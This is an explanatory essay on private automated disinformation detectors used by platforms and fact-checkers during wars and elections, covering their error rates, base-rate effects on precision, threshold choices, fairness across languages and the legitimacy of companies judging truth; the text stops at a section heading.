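# Private automated disinformation detectors in wars and elections: their errors and their legitimacy

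## What private disinformation detectors are and what their flags do

Private disinformation detectors are automated systems that companies use to flag posts, images, videos and accounts that may be false, fabricated or inauthentic. Social media platforms run them on what their users upload. Specialist vendors offer them to newsrooms and fact-checkers, and the makers of AI chatbots build similar checks into their products. During a war or an election, the results affect what people see and who can keep posting.

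Disinformation usually means false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation also includes honest mistakes. Software cannot observe intent, and few detectors check claims against the facts. Most measure something that tends to accompany deception, such as traces an image generator leaves in the pixels, close resemblance to a post that a fact-checker has rated false, or a set of accounts that keep repeating one another. Much of the trouble with these systems arises because people take a result to mean something other than what the software measured.

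Most detectors are classifiers, which are models trained to sort items into categories, usually by giving each item a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and any item that reaches it gets a flag, or positive result. For example, the image detector in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how to credit AI-made pictures in social media feeds, counts any image that scores 0.5 or higher as AI-generated. It does not show which part of the image the AI made, and it performed better on wholly generated images than on photographs with a small edit.

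### The main families of detector

Platforms' own classifiers handle the largest volume. They use a post and data about how people react to it to predict whether it is misinformation. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists the signals the company uses to find likely misinformation on Facebook, Instagram and Threads: how people respond to a post, whether they report it as false, and whether the comments express disbelief. Because these signals all come from users' reactions, an organised group that calls authentic footage fake in the comments could, in principle, raise its misinformation score.

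Matching systems look for copies of items that a person has already judged. The software converts each new upload into a short string of numbers and reports a match if that string is close enough to one on file. It does not reassess the content, so if the original rating was wrong, it repeats the error for every copy it matches.

Vendors such as Hive sell detectors of AI-made media. The customer uploads a file and gets back a percentage. These detectors depend on statistical irregularities that generators leave behind, which are often too fine for the eye to see. The detector in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) searches an image for them patch by patch.

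Watermark readers, by contrast, look for a signal that someone deliberately added. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which an encoder makes invisible changes to a finished AI image and a matching decoder later checks for them. In October 2026 Google opened a public website for such checks, which *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents as a way to recognise output from Google's AI and its partners' tools. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), the site reads marks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google warns there that it is "not a general AI detector". A hit is strong evidence because false hits are very rare by Google's account, but a clean result proves little, since the file may come from another company's generator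 or heavy editing may have removed the mark.

Provenance data, which is attached to a file and records how someone made and edited it, serves a similar purpose. The main standard is Content Credentials, which stores this history in signed form. Users can easily remove the data, and many files lose it by accident when they are uploaded.

Other tools score accounts. Bot detectors use an account's profile and posting habits to estimate whether software runs it. Coordination detectors compare accounts with each other. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, described their method in unusual detail, so it can stand in for the platforms' own methods, which outsiders know less about. They took 4.5 million tweets from the last months of 2023 and recorded which accounts each user retweeted, along with the user's hashtags, links, words and images. For each kind of item, they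 represented every account as a vector, a list of numbers that gives little weight to items everybody shares. The similarity of two accounts with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). It is 0 when the accounts have nothing in common and 1 when they share the same things in the same proportions. They then kept only the strongest 0.001% of connections between accounts and treated accounts that remained connected as a group. This left 11 groups with 541 accounts in total.

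Chatbots are the newest family of detectors and the hardest to define. The user types a question, perhaps with an image, and gets a prose answer that may rest on the model's training, web pages it finds, or an attached tool. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini chatbot, suggests asking "Is this a real video?" and explains that the app will look for a watermark and for Content Credentials. This check is much narrower than the question, because Gemini recognises only Google's own watermarks and can miss a fabrication from any other generator that carries no Content Credentials.

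### AI-made, false and forbidden

A detector of AI-made media estimates how a file was made, not whether a claim is true. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of images that circulated with news claims, separates the two questions because a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story without any AI content. An AI detector is correct to pass such a photograph, even though the reader is still misled.

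Fact-checkers' categories follow the same line. In Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, the rating "False" covers authentic footage that someone offers as proof of an unrelated event, while "Altered" covers media that someone edited or synthesised in a misleading way. AI-made media can also accompany a true claim. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged it likely to be AI-generated, as the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* recounts, yet the attack on the prison had taken place. (The Oversight Board is a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions.)

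Whether content is false and whether it breaks a platform's rules are separate questions. Meta removes some kinds of misinformation, including claims that expert partners find likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm. Falsehoods that break none of its rules may stay up, though the company may limit their spread. True material can also break the rules, for instance by glorifying an armed group. Removing or restricting content that a platform's own rules allow is usually called over-enforcement. Platforms use separate classifiers to find violent, hateful or terrorist content, and much of the best evidence from wars concerns these classifiers. Their failures are instructive because they face the same languages, surges in content and poor footage as disinformation detectors, but they do not assess truth, so their error rates cannot be applied to disinformation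 detectors.

Coordination is also distinct from falsehood. Elmas and colleagues checked 191 widely amplified posts from 11 coordinated groups and found 12 misleading ones, all from three of the groups. The other groups mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. A platform that treated all coordinated accounts as spreaders of falsehood would have silenced many people for campaigning together.

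### Words for errors

A detector produces a false positive when it flags an authentic or permitted item, and a false negative when it lets through a fabricated or forbidden one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested five AI-image detectors working together on 2,000 images and reported 66 false positives and 40 false negatives.

Two rates describe false positives, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that the detector flags. A photographer can use it to estimate how likely her genuine picture is to be flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake, which is what a moderator reviewing a queue of flags needs to know. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are fake. Where fakes are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

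Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Elmas and colleagues labelled 618 pairs of images by hand to decide how similar two images must be to count as copies. They chose a strict cut-off. Of the pairs it matched, 98% were copies or near-copies, but it found only 64% of the exact duplicates. A looser cut-off would have found more duplicates but also matched more unrelated images. On a platform, missing a duplicate leaves a fabricated video circulating without its label, while a wrong match puts the label on an unrelated post.

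### From flag to consequence

Suppose a user outside the United States posts a video of an explosion on Facebook, and Meta's classifier predicts that it is misinformation. The post joins a queue for independent fact-checkers. Some of Meta's systems also show it lower in people's feeds based on the prediction alone, so it can lose part of its audience before anyone reviews it. Whether this happens depends on which system flagged it, and on the country and language.

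Fact-checkers may never review a flagged post, because Meta flags more potential misinformation than they can check. In June 2025, a fabricated video of ruins in the Israeli city of Haifa went through this queue without anyone rating it. The same backlog can leave an authentic post uncleared, although Meta describes the demotion as temporary.

If a fact-checker rates the video False or Altered, Meta attaches a visible label to the post and warns people who try to share it. Meta also sharply reduces the post's reach, stops recommending it and bars it from advertisements. It then labels identical and nearly identical copies. It generally doesn't label posts that make the same claim in other words, because a small change of wording can change whether a claim is true.

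Meta also penalizes people who repeatedly share material with these ratings. According to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, all of their posts, including accurate ones, appear lower in the feed for 90 days. Pages and groups also lose the ability to advertise and earn money. Meta removes a post only if it breaks the platform's rules, not merely because a fact-checker rated it. It can also remove accounts that break its authenticity rules, along with everything they have posted.

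Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, and stop demoting fact-checked posts for people there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too, but gave no date for the replacement. The Oversight Board objected that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

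### How a vendor's score becomes a platform's label

Fact-checkers use detectors too. On 17 November 2026 an account on X posted a video of the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links occupied Crimea to Russia. According to the caption, Ukrainian strikes had brought down an arch and the roadway. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) rejected the video based on results from two online tools. Hive's detector put the likelihood of AI-generated or deepfake content at 98.6%, and Google's tool found a SynthID watermark.

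The conclusion that the clip was fabricated looks sound, mostly because of the watermark. Hive's figure came without an error rate and would have been much weaker support on its own. But Ukraine had attacked the bridge, and its security service confirmed the caption's central claim, stating that one arch and the road span beneath it "were completely destroyed". Lead Stories included that statement and limited its verdict to the video, but someone who saw only the word "FAKE" in the headline could easily conclude that the bridge was still standing.

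A vendor's percentage can support a fact-checker's verdict, which can in turn support a platform's label. Meta told the Oversight Board that, when it decides whether media is AI-made, it considers fact-checkers who can give a technical basis for their finding, and that a reference to an AI detection model counts as a technical basis. Meta has three labels for such media, and it can apply only the mildest automatically. A fact-checker's rating can also spread to matching posts by other people.

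Each party in this chain relies on the one before it and knows less about how uncertain the result is. The vendor knows, or can find out, how often its model errs on poor footage, but the fact-checker sees only a percentage and the reader sees only a notice. Some developers warn against using their detectors this way. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* advises those who deploy its detector to show its level of confidence, to offer a means of redress, and not to treat its output as a final verdict.

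### Why war is hard for detectors

Footage from a war rarely reaches a detector in its original state. A witness films on a phone, a messaging app compresses the file, someone takes a screenshot, and another platform compresses it again. This degrades the fine traces that many detectors need. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the images that the detectors got wrong were more compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36. In *Déjà VAE* (2026), a single resizing and re-saving, or a mild blur, lowered the performance of trained detectors by 19 to 27 points. Ordinary sharing alters everyone's pictures in this way, and anyone who wants to get a fake past a detector can do it deliberately.

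During an internet blackout, there is less other evidence to check, such as videos of the same street from another angle or witnesses who can be phoned. The Oversight Board notes that blackouts in the Israel–Iran war left an information vacuum that deceptive AI-generated media quickly filled. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel at the time but none in Iran.

A text classifier learns from labelled examples and will tend to do worse on a dialect with few of them. The collection that Elmas and colleagues used was 93.5% English, 5.4% Arabic and 0.03% Hebrew, even though its search terms included Arabic and Hebrew.

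Wars also begin suddenly. The volume of posts jumps, and the events are unlike those in the detectors' training data. Meta activated its crisis protocol for the Israel–Iran war, but its automated moderation kept using the existing models and thresholds.

Some people also have a reason to defeat the system. Some alter a fabricated video slightly so that matching fails, and adding a line of text across the picture may be enough. Others dismiss true evidence as fake. The advantage they gain, called the liar's dividend, grows as convincing fakes become common. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes what followed the US strikes that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed it was authentic.

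The same paper describes Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated because the English embroidery on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles. Google lists garbled text among the signs of AI generation that people can look for when checking an image by eye.

Accuracy alone would not settle these disputes, because the parties also disagree about who may judge. A judge has normative legitimacy if it has a justified right to decide, and perceived legitimacy if people accept it. In wartime, a judge can easily have one without the other. An American company may correctly label an Iranian video and convince nobody in Iran, and the side that a wrong label helps may welcome it.

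## How rare events, thresholds and unequal costs shape errors

Even a detector that both sides in a war trusted would make mistakes. The number and kind of mistakes depend on the software, how common fakes are among the posts it examines, and how its operator weighs flagging a genuine post against missing a fake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and mistakenly flags 5% of the authentic posts. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 authentic posts. Only about 15% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies about 95% of all posts correctly.

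Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any set of rates. Let *π* be the base rate, *t* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate. The probability that a random post is fake and gets a flag is *πt*, and the probability that it is authentic and gets a flag is (1 − *π*)*f*. Precision is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

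If 20% of the posts are fake, the same detector produces 180,000 right flags and 40,000 wrong ones, and its precision is 82%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a post is fake by *t*/*f*, which here is 90/5, or 18. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of 15%. At a base rate of 20%, they rise from 1:4 to 18:4, or 82%.

When fakes are rare, reducing the false positive rate helps far more than catching a few more fakes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of authentic items. If 1% of all items are fake, about 48% of its flags are right.

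Detectors with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in how often they wrongly flag real images. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the combined system and its best single detector were both 94.7% accurate on a test set of half real and half AI-made faces. But the combined system wrongly flagged 6.6% of the real faces, while the single detector wrongly flagged only 0.7%. The table shows what share of flags would be correct if those rates held elsewhere.

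| Base rate | Example detector (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | Combined system (96%, 6.6%) | Best single detector (90%, 0.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% | 13% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Both real systems would probably do worse in practice, because the real and AI-made faces in that test had different compression settings. A detector could have told them apart by those settings alone.

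Base rates vary widely between platforms. In Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, professional fact-checkers rated random samples of posts from France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. Weighted by how many people saw them, 25% of the posts on TikTok were false or misleading, 11% on X and 1% on LinkedIn. The example detector's precision would be 86% on the TikTok sample and 15% on the LinkedIn one. All the posts were about matters of public interest, such as health and the war in Ukraine, so the share among all posts is presumably lower. On X, posts with AI-made images or video made up 4.4% of the misleading posts, or roughly 0.5% of the sample.

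Operators seldom know their base rate precisely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against deceptive calls and similar attacks, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, because attacks make up a larger share of what is checked then. A platform could similarly run its detector only on posts that are spreading quickly or that users have reported. This improves precision only if a larger share of those posts are fake, and an organised campaign of false reports could undo the benefit.

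### The costs behind a threshold

Whether flags are right often enough to justify acting on them depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a post is fake, C_FP the cost of acting against an authentic post and C_FN the cost of leaving a fake alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

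*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derived a general version of this rule that also allows for the costs of correct decisions.

If a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad, the right threshold is 50%, a common default. A threshold of 80% implies that a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss, while 25% implies that it is only a third as bad. Meta reportedly lowered its threshold from 80% to 25% for Palestinian users in October 2023 (Ynetnews, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*), though this applied to offensive content rather than falsehoods.

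Under this rule, it can make sense to act against something that is probably genuine. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because it loses little by annoying a customer and could lose a lot to a thief. In war, the harms from the two kinds of error are seldom so unequal. A fabricated evacuation order could send people into danger, and holding back a real one could leave people in danger.

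How much harm an error does also depends on what the operator does with the flag. Asking a moderator to look at an authentic post wastes a few minutes, whereas publicly calling it fake can ruin someone's reputation. If a wasted review is a twentieth as bad as a missed fake, a post should go to a moderator once its probability of being fake passes about 5%. If deleting an authentic post is nine times as bad as missing a fake, the operator should delete a post only once that probability passes 90%. Jia and colleagues likewise note that a score good enough for deciding what to review first may be far too weak for a public accusation.

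### When a crisis justifies a lower threshold

A platform can have a good reason to lower its threshold in a crisis even if it cares as much about wrong flags as before, because scores calibrated in peacetime may now be too low.

Suppose a detector's scores are accurate when 1% of posts are fake, and then war raises the share to 10%. The odds that a random post is fake rise elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. If nothing else changes, the odds for each individual post also rise elevenfold, so a post scored at about 27% (odds of 4:11) now has an 80% probability of being fake (odds of 4:1). An operator who wants to keep acting at a true probability of 80% therefore has to lower the threshold on the old scores to about 27%. Leaving it at 80% would mean acting only when the true probability reached 98%, a much stricter policy than the operator chose.

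Elkan proved the general result, which can be written as

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The argument holds only if the old scores were calibrated, meaning that about 27% of the posts with a score of 27% were fake. If only 5% of those posts had been fake in peacetime, the elevenfold increase in the odds would bring the share to 37%, well short of 80%. Many detectors are not calibrated. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) tested 36 models on 100 deliberately difficult images. Some models were good at scoring fakes higher than real images but made poor decisions at the default threshold of 0.5, so their scores should not be read as probabilities.

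The share of fakes also has to rise, not just their number. If every kind of post becomes ten times as common, the share is still 1%, and a post scored at 27% still has a 27% chance of being fake. Nearly three-quarters of the flags on posts with that score would be wrong. Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories after 7 October 2023, but one cannot tell from such a count what share broke the rules. Higher volume might still justify faster action, because reviewers fall behind and missed fakes stay up longer. But appeals also pile up, so wrong flags do more damage.

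Finally, authentic posts and fakes must each keep getting the same scores as before, which is doubtful in war. People post more images of smoke, ruins and wounded bodies, often in badly compressed footage, and a detector may flag such material even when it is real. Suppose the example detector's false positive rate rises from 5% to 20% as the base rate rises to 10%. Its precision is then 33%, not the 67% the operator would expect. If a detector can no longer distinguish real posts from fakes, its precision equals the base rate at any threshold. None of the models in *Fusion Under Component Failure* clearly beat guessing on a set of 80 screenshots, and lowering the threshold of such a model flags more authentic posts as well as more fakes.

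An operator can check much of this by having people review a random sample of posts. In a sample of 1,000, they would find around 10 fakes if the base rate were 1% and around 100 if it were 10%, a difference too large to be chance. They could also sample posts with scores near the proposed threshold and count the fakes. Judging those posts may be difficult during a blackout, but without some such check the operator is guessing. Once it has an estimate of the base rate, the operator can recalibrate the scores instead of lowering the threshold. Either change flags the same posts, but recalibrating also records the assumed base rate.

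That record matters because a company can lower its threshold for very different reasons. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision rule depends only on the ratio between the two classes of base rate times cost. An elevenfold rise in the odds of fakes therefore has the same effect as deciding that a miss matters eleven times as much as before, relative to a wrong flag. Someone who sees only the new threshold cannot tell whether the company found more fakes or became less worried about silencing people.

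### Trying tools until one agrees

Journalists, activists and ordinary users can often choose from several detectors. If five independent tools each have a false positive rate of 5%, the probability that all of them pass a real image is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so there is a 23% chance that at least one labels it fake. With ten tools, the chance is 40%. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph can keep trying tools until one labels it fake, then post a screenshot of that result and leave out the others.

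The same trick can make a fake look real. If each tool catches 90% of fakes, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five passes a given fake as real.

Precision falls sharply when a flag from any one of the five tools is treated as proof that content is fake. At a 1% base rate, 15% of a single tool's flags in this example are correct, compared with only about 4% under the five-tool rule. To keep the combined false positive rate at 5%, each tool would need a rate of about 1%.

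*Fusion Under Component Failure* tested this rule on its 2,000 faces. One detector wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces, and the combined verdict wrongly flagged all of them too. Combined accuracy fell to 72%, although the best detector alone reached 94.7%.

Requiring several tools to agree is safer, but the benefit depends on how independent their errors are. If five tools erred independently, all of them would flag the same real image about three times in ten million. Real tools often learn from similar data or detect the same traces, so several can wrongly flag the same badly compressed photograph. If the tools always erred together, five flags would be no stronger evidence than one. Jia and colleagues therefore treat agreement as informative only when the person relying on it understands what the tools have in common. Vendors rarely publish enough about their models for a newsroom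 to judge this. A newsroom can at least choose its tools before seeing any results and publish what each one returned.

### Why error rates differ between languages

A war may sharply raise the share of fakes in Arabic or Ukrainian posts but hardly change the share in Portuguese posts. Base rates then seem to support a lower threshold for some languages than for others. A Meta spokesperson gave a similar reason for the company's lower threshold in the Palestinian territories, saying that more of the comments there broke its rules.

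Part of the difference in errors comes from the classifier itself, which tends to perform worse in dialects with few training examples. It may also score all posts in such a dialect higher, for example because an everyday word appeared mostly in forbidden posts in its training data. Better data and separate calibration for each language can reduce these problems.

Some of the difference in errors between languages would remain even if the model worked equally well in all of them. Suppose two languages have 100,000 posts each, and fakes make up 1% of the posts in one and 10% in the other. The platform adjusts its system so that, in both languages, it catches 60% of fakes and 80% of its flags are right. Where fakes are rare, it makes 600 right flags and 150 wrong ones, which hit 0.15% of authentic posts. Where fakes are common, it makes 6,000 right flags and 1,500 wrong ones, which hit 1.7%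 of authentic posts. An authentic post is therefore eleven times as likely to be flagged where fakes are common, even though flags are equally reliable in both languages.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this result:

false positive rate = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates and equal precision, they cannot also have equal rates of both kinds of error, unless the detector is perfect. Chouldechova made this point about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true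 because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores that holds before anyone sets a threshold. Applied to this example, it considers three conditions: a given score means the same probability in every group, the average score of authentic items is the same in every group, and so is the average score of fakes. A system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

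A platform therefore has to choose what to equalise across languages. It could wrongly flag 5% of authentic posts and catch 90% of fakes in every language. Speakers might find that fair, but only 15% of flags would be right in a language where fakes make up 1% of posts, against 67% where they make up 10%. If the platform labelled flagged posts without reviewing them, readers would have much less reason to trust its labels in the language with fewer fakes.

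These theorems do not justify every gap. If the false positive rate in one language is higher than its base rate can explain, the likely causes are a weak model or a badly chosen threshold. The base rate also needs to come from a random sample. If a platform estimates it from past flags, a classifier that flags too many Arabic posts will make Arabic fakes look more common than they are, which will seem to justify flagging even more Arabic posts.

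Global averages can hide high error rates in individual languages. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples removed content in several languages to produce one worldwide estimate. If 1% of removals were in a language where only half were right, and precision elsewhere was 98.5%, the worldwide figure would still be about 98%. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta employees that its AI moderation misses nuance, particularly outside English. Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do on average, which could be true even if the employees are right.

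### Who bears which cost

The rule for setting a threshold requires one number for the harm of a wrong flag and one for the harm of a miss. But each mistake hurts several groups, and most of them have no part in choosing those numbers.

A wrong flag most directly harms the speaker, who may lose an audience, income or an account. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only through more AI. Those bans were not specifically for disinformation, but a wrongly banned user loses the same things whatever the reason. A platform can reduce this harm without changing its threshold. During the war in Gaza, according to the Oversight Board, Meta withheld the strikes that normally follow some automatic removals. This spared users further penalties, although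 their posts were still removed.

A missed fake misleads audiences, and a wrong removal keeps them from seeing what happened. In November 2023 Instagram automatically removed a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, under its rules on graphic violence. JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023) quotes the Oversight Board's conclusion that too little human oversight of automation in a crisis can lead to the removal of "speech that may be of significant public interest".

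Victims can have much more to lose. A fabricated atrocity can provoke attacks on the people blamed for it. A wrong "fake" label on real footage can persuade others that the victims' suffering never happened, or keep the victims from getting help, as the accusations against Saeed Ismail could have done.

War crimes investigators need authentic footage, preferably with its upload time and the account it came from. If a platform removes a video before they find it, they may never know it existed. The damage may appear only years later, at a trial, and nobody will trace it back to the detector's threshold. Investigators also lose time ruling out fakes that the detector missed.

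The platform pays for reviewers and appeals, and risks bad publicity and fines. It chooses the threshold but bears only some of the harm, so the threshold that is cheapest for the company may be wrong for everyone else. The way it counts mistakes can also make them look small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) instead measured wrongful removals as a share of everything people had posted and put them below 0.1%. People posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, so a rate under that limit could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. These figures cover all of Meta's content rules, not disinformation alone.

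Meta has begun to estimate the number of wrongful removals as well as the rate. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that major events can raise this number, and that it grows with the amount of enforcement even if precision stays the same. For people living through a war, this means more wrongful removals when they most need to be heard.

People could reasonably want very different thresholds. A reporter who depends on her account might consider a wrongful removal ten times as bad as a missed fake, which gives a threshold of 91%. A family named in a fabricated call to violence might consider the missed fake ten times as bad, which gives 9%. The platform usually sets one threshold for both.

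## Arguments over who may judge truth in a war or an election

A company that sets one threshold for both the reporter and the threatened family is making a moral decision, and neither of them chose that company. In *Lecture II*, a philosophical lecture on online communication, Lazar (2024) treats the power of platforms as suspect until someone justifies it. A platform could justify its power by using it for the right ends, in the right ways and with proper authority, but Lazar thinks today's platforms fall short on all three. Their defenders can reply that somebody has to judge what is true and that the other candidates are worse.

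### The case for private judgment

Courts and governments cannot keep up with what people post. Douek (2021) reports in *Governing Online Speech* that Facebook acted on more than 105 million items in the last three months of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts. No court could hear that many cases, and in a war a ruling a week late may be useless. Douek concludes that private companies will have to remain the first to moderate posts.

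The need for speed means that companies must make the first decision, but someone else could still write the standard or hear the appeal. It also favours steps that are easy to undo, such as sending a post to a reviewer. A company that can act quickly on nudity may still be slow to act on false claims, as Meta was with the fabricated Haifa video.

Defenders also argue that a company has a right to run its own service. The First Amendment restrains the American government, not private firms, and it would prevent Congress from banning much that few people want to see, such as the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch massacre. Many platforms would become unusable if they could not set their own rules. A label is arguably also the company's own speech, since anyone may say that a video looks fake.

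But unlike most critics, Meta also controls how many people see the post and everything else its author shares. The right to refuse material also doesn't make a company a good judge of fact, just as a bookshop's decision not to stock a history of a war doesn't settle who started the war.

A better argument is that a company based elsewhere usually has less at stake in a war or an election than the government does. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2022) told a UN inquiry that all sides in a war often spread a distorted picture of the enemy, and that combatants try to hide their own abuses. The law of war tolerates much of this. In *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts*, the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, Khan (2022), explains that it permits ruses and propaganda meant to weaken the enemy's will. A government that may lawfully deceive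 people about a war is a poor judge of what is true about it. In an election, the governing party is one of the contestants.

The record of governments that do judge truth supports this argument. Khan describes states that passed "false news" laws, closed independent media or shut down the internet, either to fight disinformation or to promote their own. Russia criminalised independent reporting on its war in Ukraine.

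Still, the dangers of a ministry of truth do not show that companies should decide alone. *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2021) found the responses of both states and companies harmful to human rights. A state can regulate how companies decide without itself deciding what happened on the battlefield. After Twitter removed Donald Trump's account in January 2021, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, reportedly criticised the decision and suggested a law on online speech like Germany's own (*Regulating Speech Online*, 2022). The German law requires platforms to remove hate speech and follow a transparent process. But short removal deadlines in such laws can push companies to delete more than they should.

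Governments and companies can also act together. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, argues that the old model of a government facing a speaker no longer fits, because others are now involved. A government that could not lawfully silence a critic may ask a platform to do so. Civil society groups told Khan that companies give in to such pressure during conflicts, so companies may be less detached from a conflict than they appear.

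### Mandate, secrecy and money

Lazar argues that the people who exercise this power are owners, badly treated contract workers or, at best, oversight boards with no democratic authority. This objection is strongest in an election within one country, where voters could authorise rules through their parliament. In a war between two countries, no electorate includes both sides, and a mandate from one side would make the judge less acceptable to the other.

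*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) found that the public disagreed over how to treat many individual misleading articles, and it proposes basing rules on the judgments of citizen panels. For the Israel–Iran war, people would first disagree about who should sit on the panel. Lack of a mandate therefore cannot disqualify companies from judging wartime material, because nobody else has one either. But without a mandate, companies have a greater need to publish their rules and answer for their mistakes.

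The Oversight Board noted in its decision on the Haifa video that the only detailed public description of Meta's three labels for manipulated media was in the Board's own rulings, so users could not learn from Meta what would earn a label. Companies should disclose what their labels mean and how often their detectors are wrong, though they can fairly object that publishing every signal a detector uses would help people evade it. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, sensibly recommended publishing the key guidance that moderators use while withholding what adversaries could exploit.

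Companies that judge what is true can also have a financial interest in the verdict. Platforms earn advertising revenue from people's attention, and fabricated war footage attracts attention. The page that posted the Haifa video was eligible to earn money through a Meta programme. Meta investigated the accounts behind the page, and removed it, only after the Board asked about them. A vendor of AI-image detectors may have the opposite incentive, since its product looks more useful when it finds more fakes. Both interests are reasons to want error rates from someone other than the company concerned, though neither proves that a particular verdict is wrong.

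### Why no judge stands at an equal distance

BSR wrote that "Meta's role is not to arbitrate this conflict", but to keep its platforms from making the conflict worse. But the United States, where Meta is based, had already taken a position on one of the parties. American law forbids companies to give "material support" to groups the government designates as foreign terrorist organisations, and Meta includes those designations in its rules on dangerous organisations. According to BSR, the designations focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim, so Meta's rules are more likely to affect Palestinians and Arabic speakers.

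Meta's rules made no exception for praising a designated group's work in government. Because Hamas, a designated group, governed Gaza, Palestinians could not post some kinds of political comment that Israelis could. In May 2021, a contractor's employee also mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a block list after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, but it found policies and practices that affected Palestinians differently.

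These rules show how a company can take on its government's view of a war. They don't show that Meta's misinformation labels favour one side, because they concern terrorism rather than whether posts are true. A platform that removes many posts from one side may also have less material for checking disputed claims, and people on that side have less reason to trust its verdicts.

Even a company with no home state could not treat both sides equally in every sense. If a blackout leaves people in one country passing around compressed copies, a detector that uses the same threshold for both sides will wrongly flag more of that country's authentic footage. Separate thresholds could even out those errors, but then two videos with the same score could be treated differently depending on which side they came from. Turning the detector off would help whichever side made the more convincing fakes.

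A company can choose its rules before it knows whom they will help, and apply them in every war. Khan doubts that companies do even this. Several took widely publicised steps over Ukraine, but much less is known about what they did in other conflicts.

### The human-rights test

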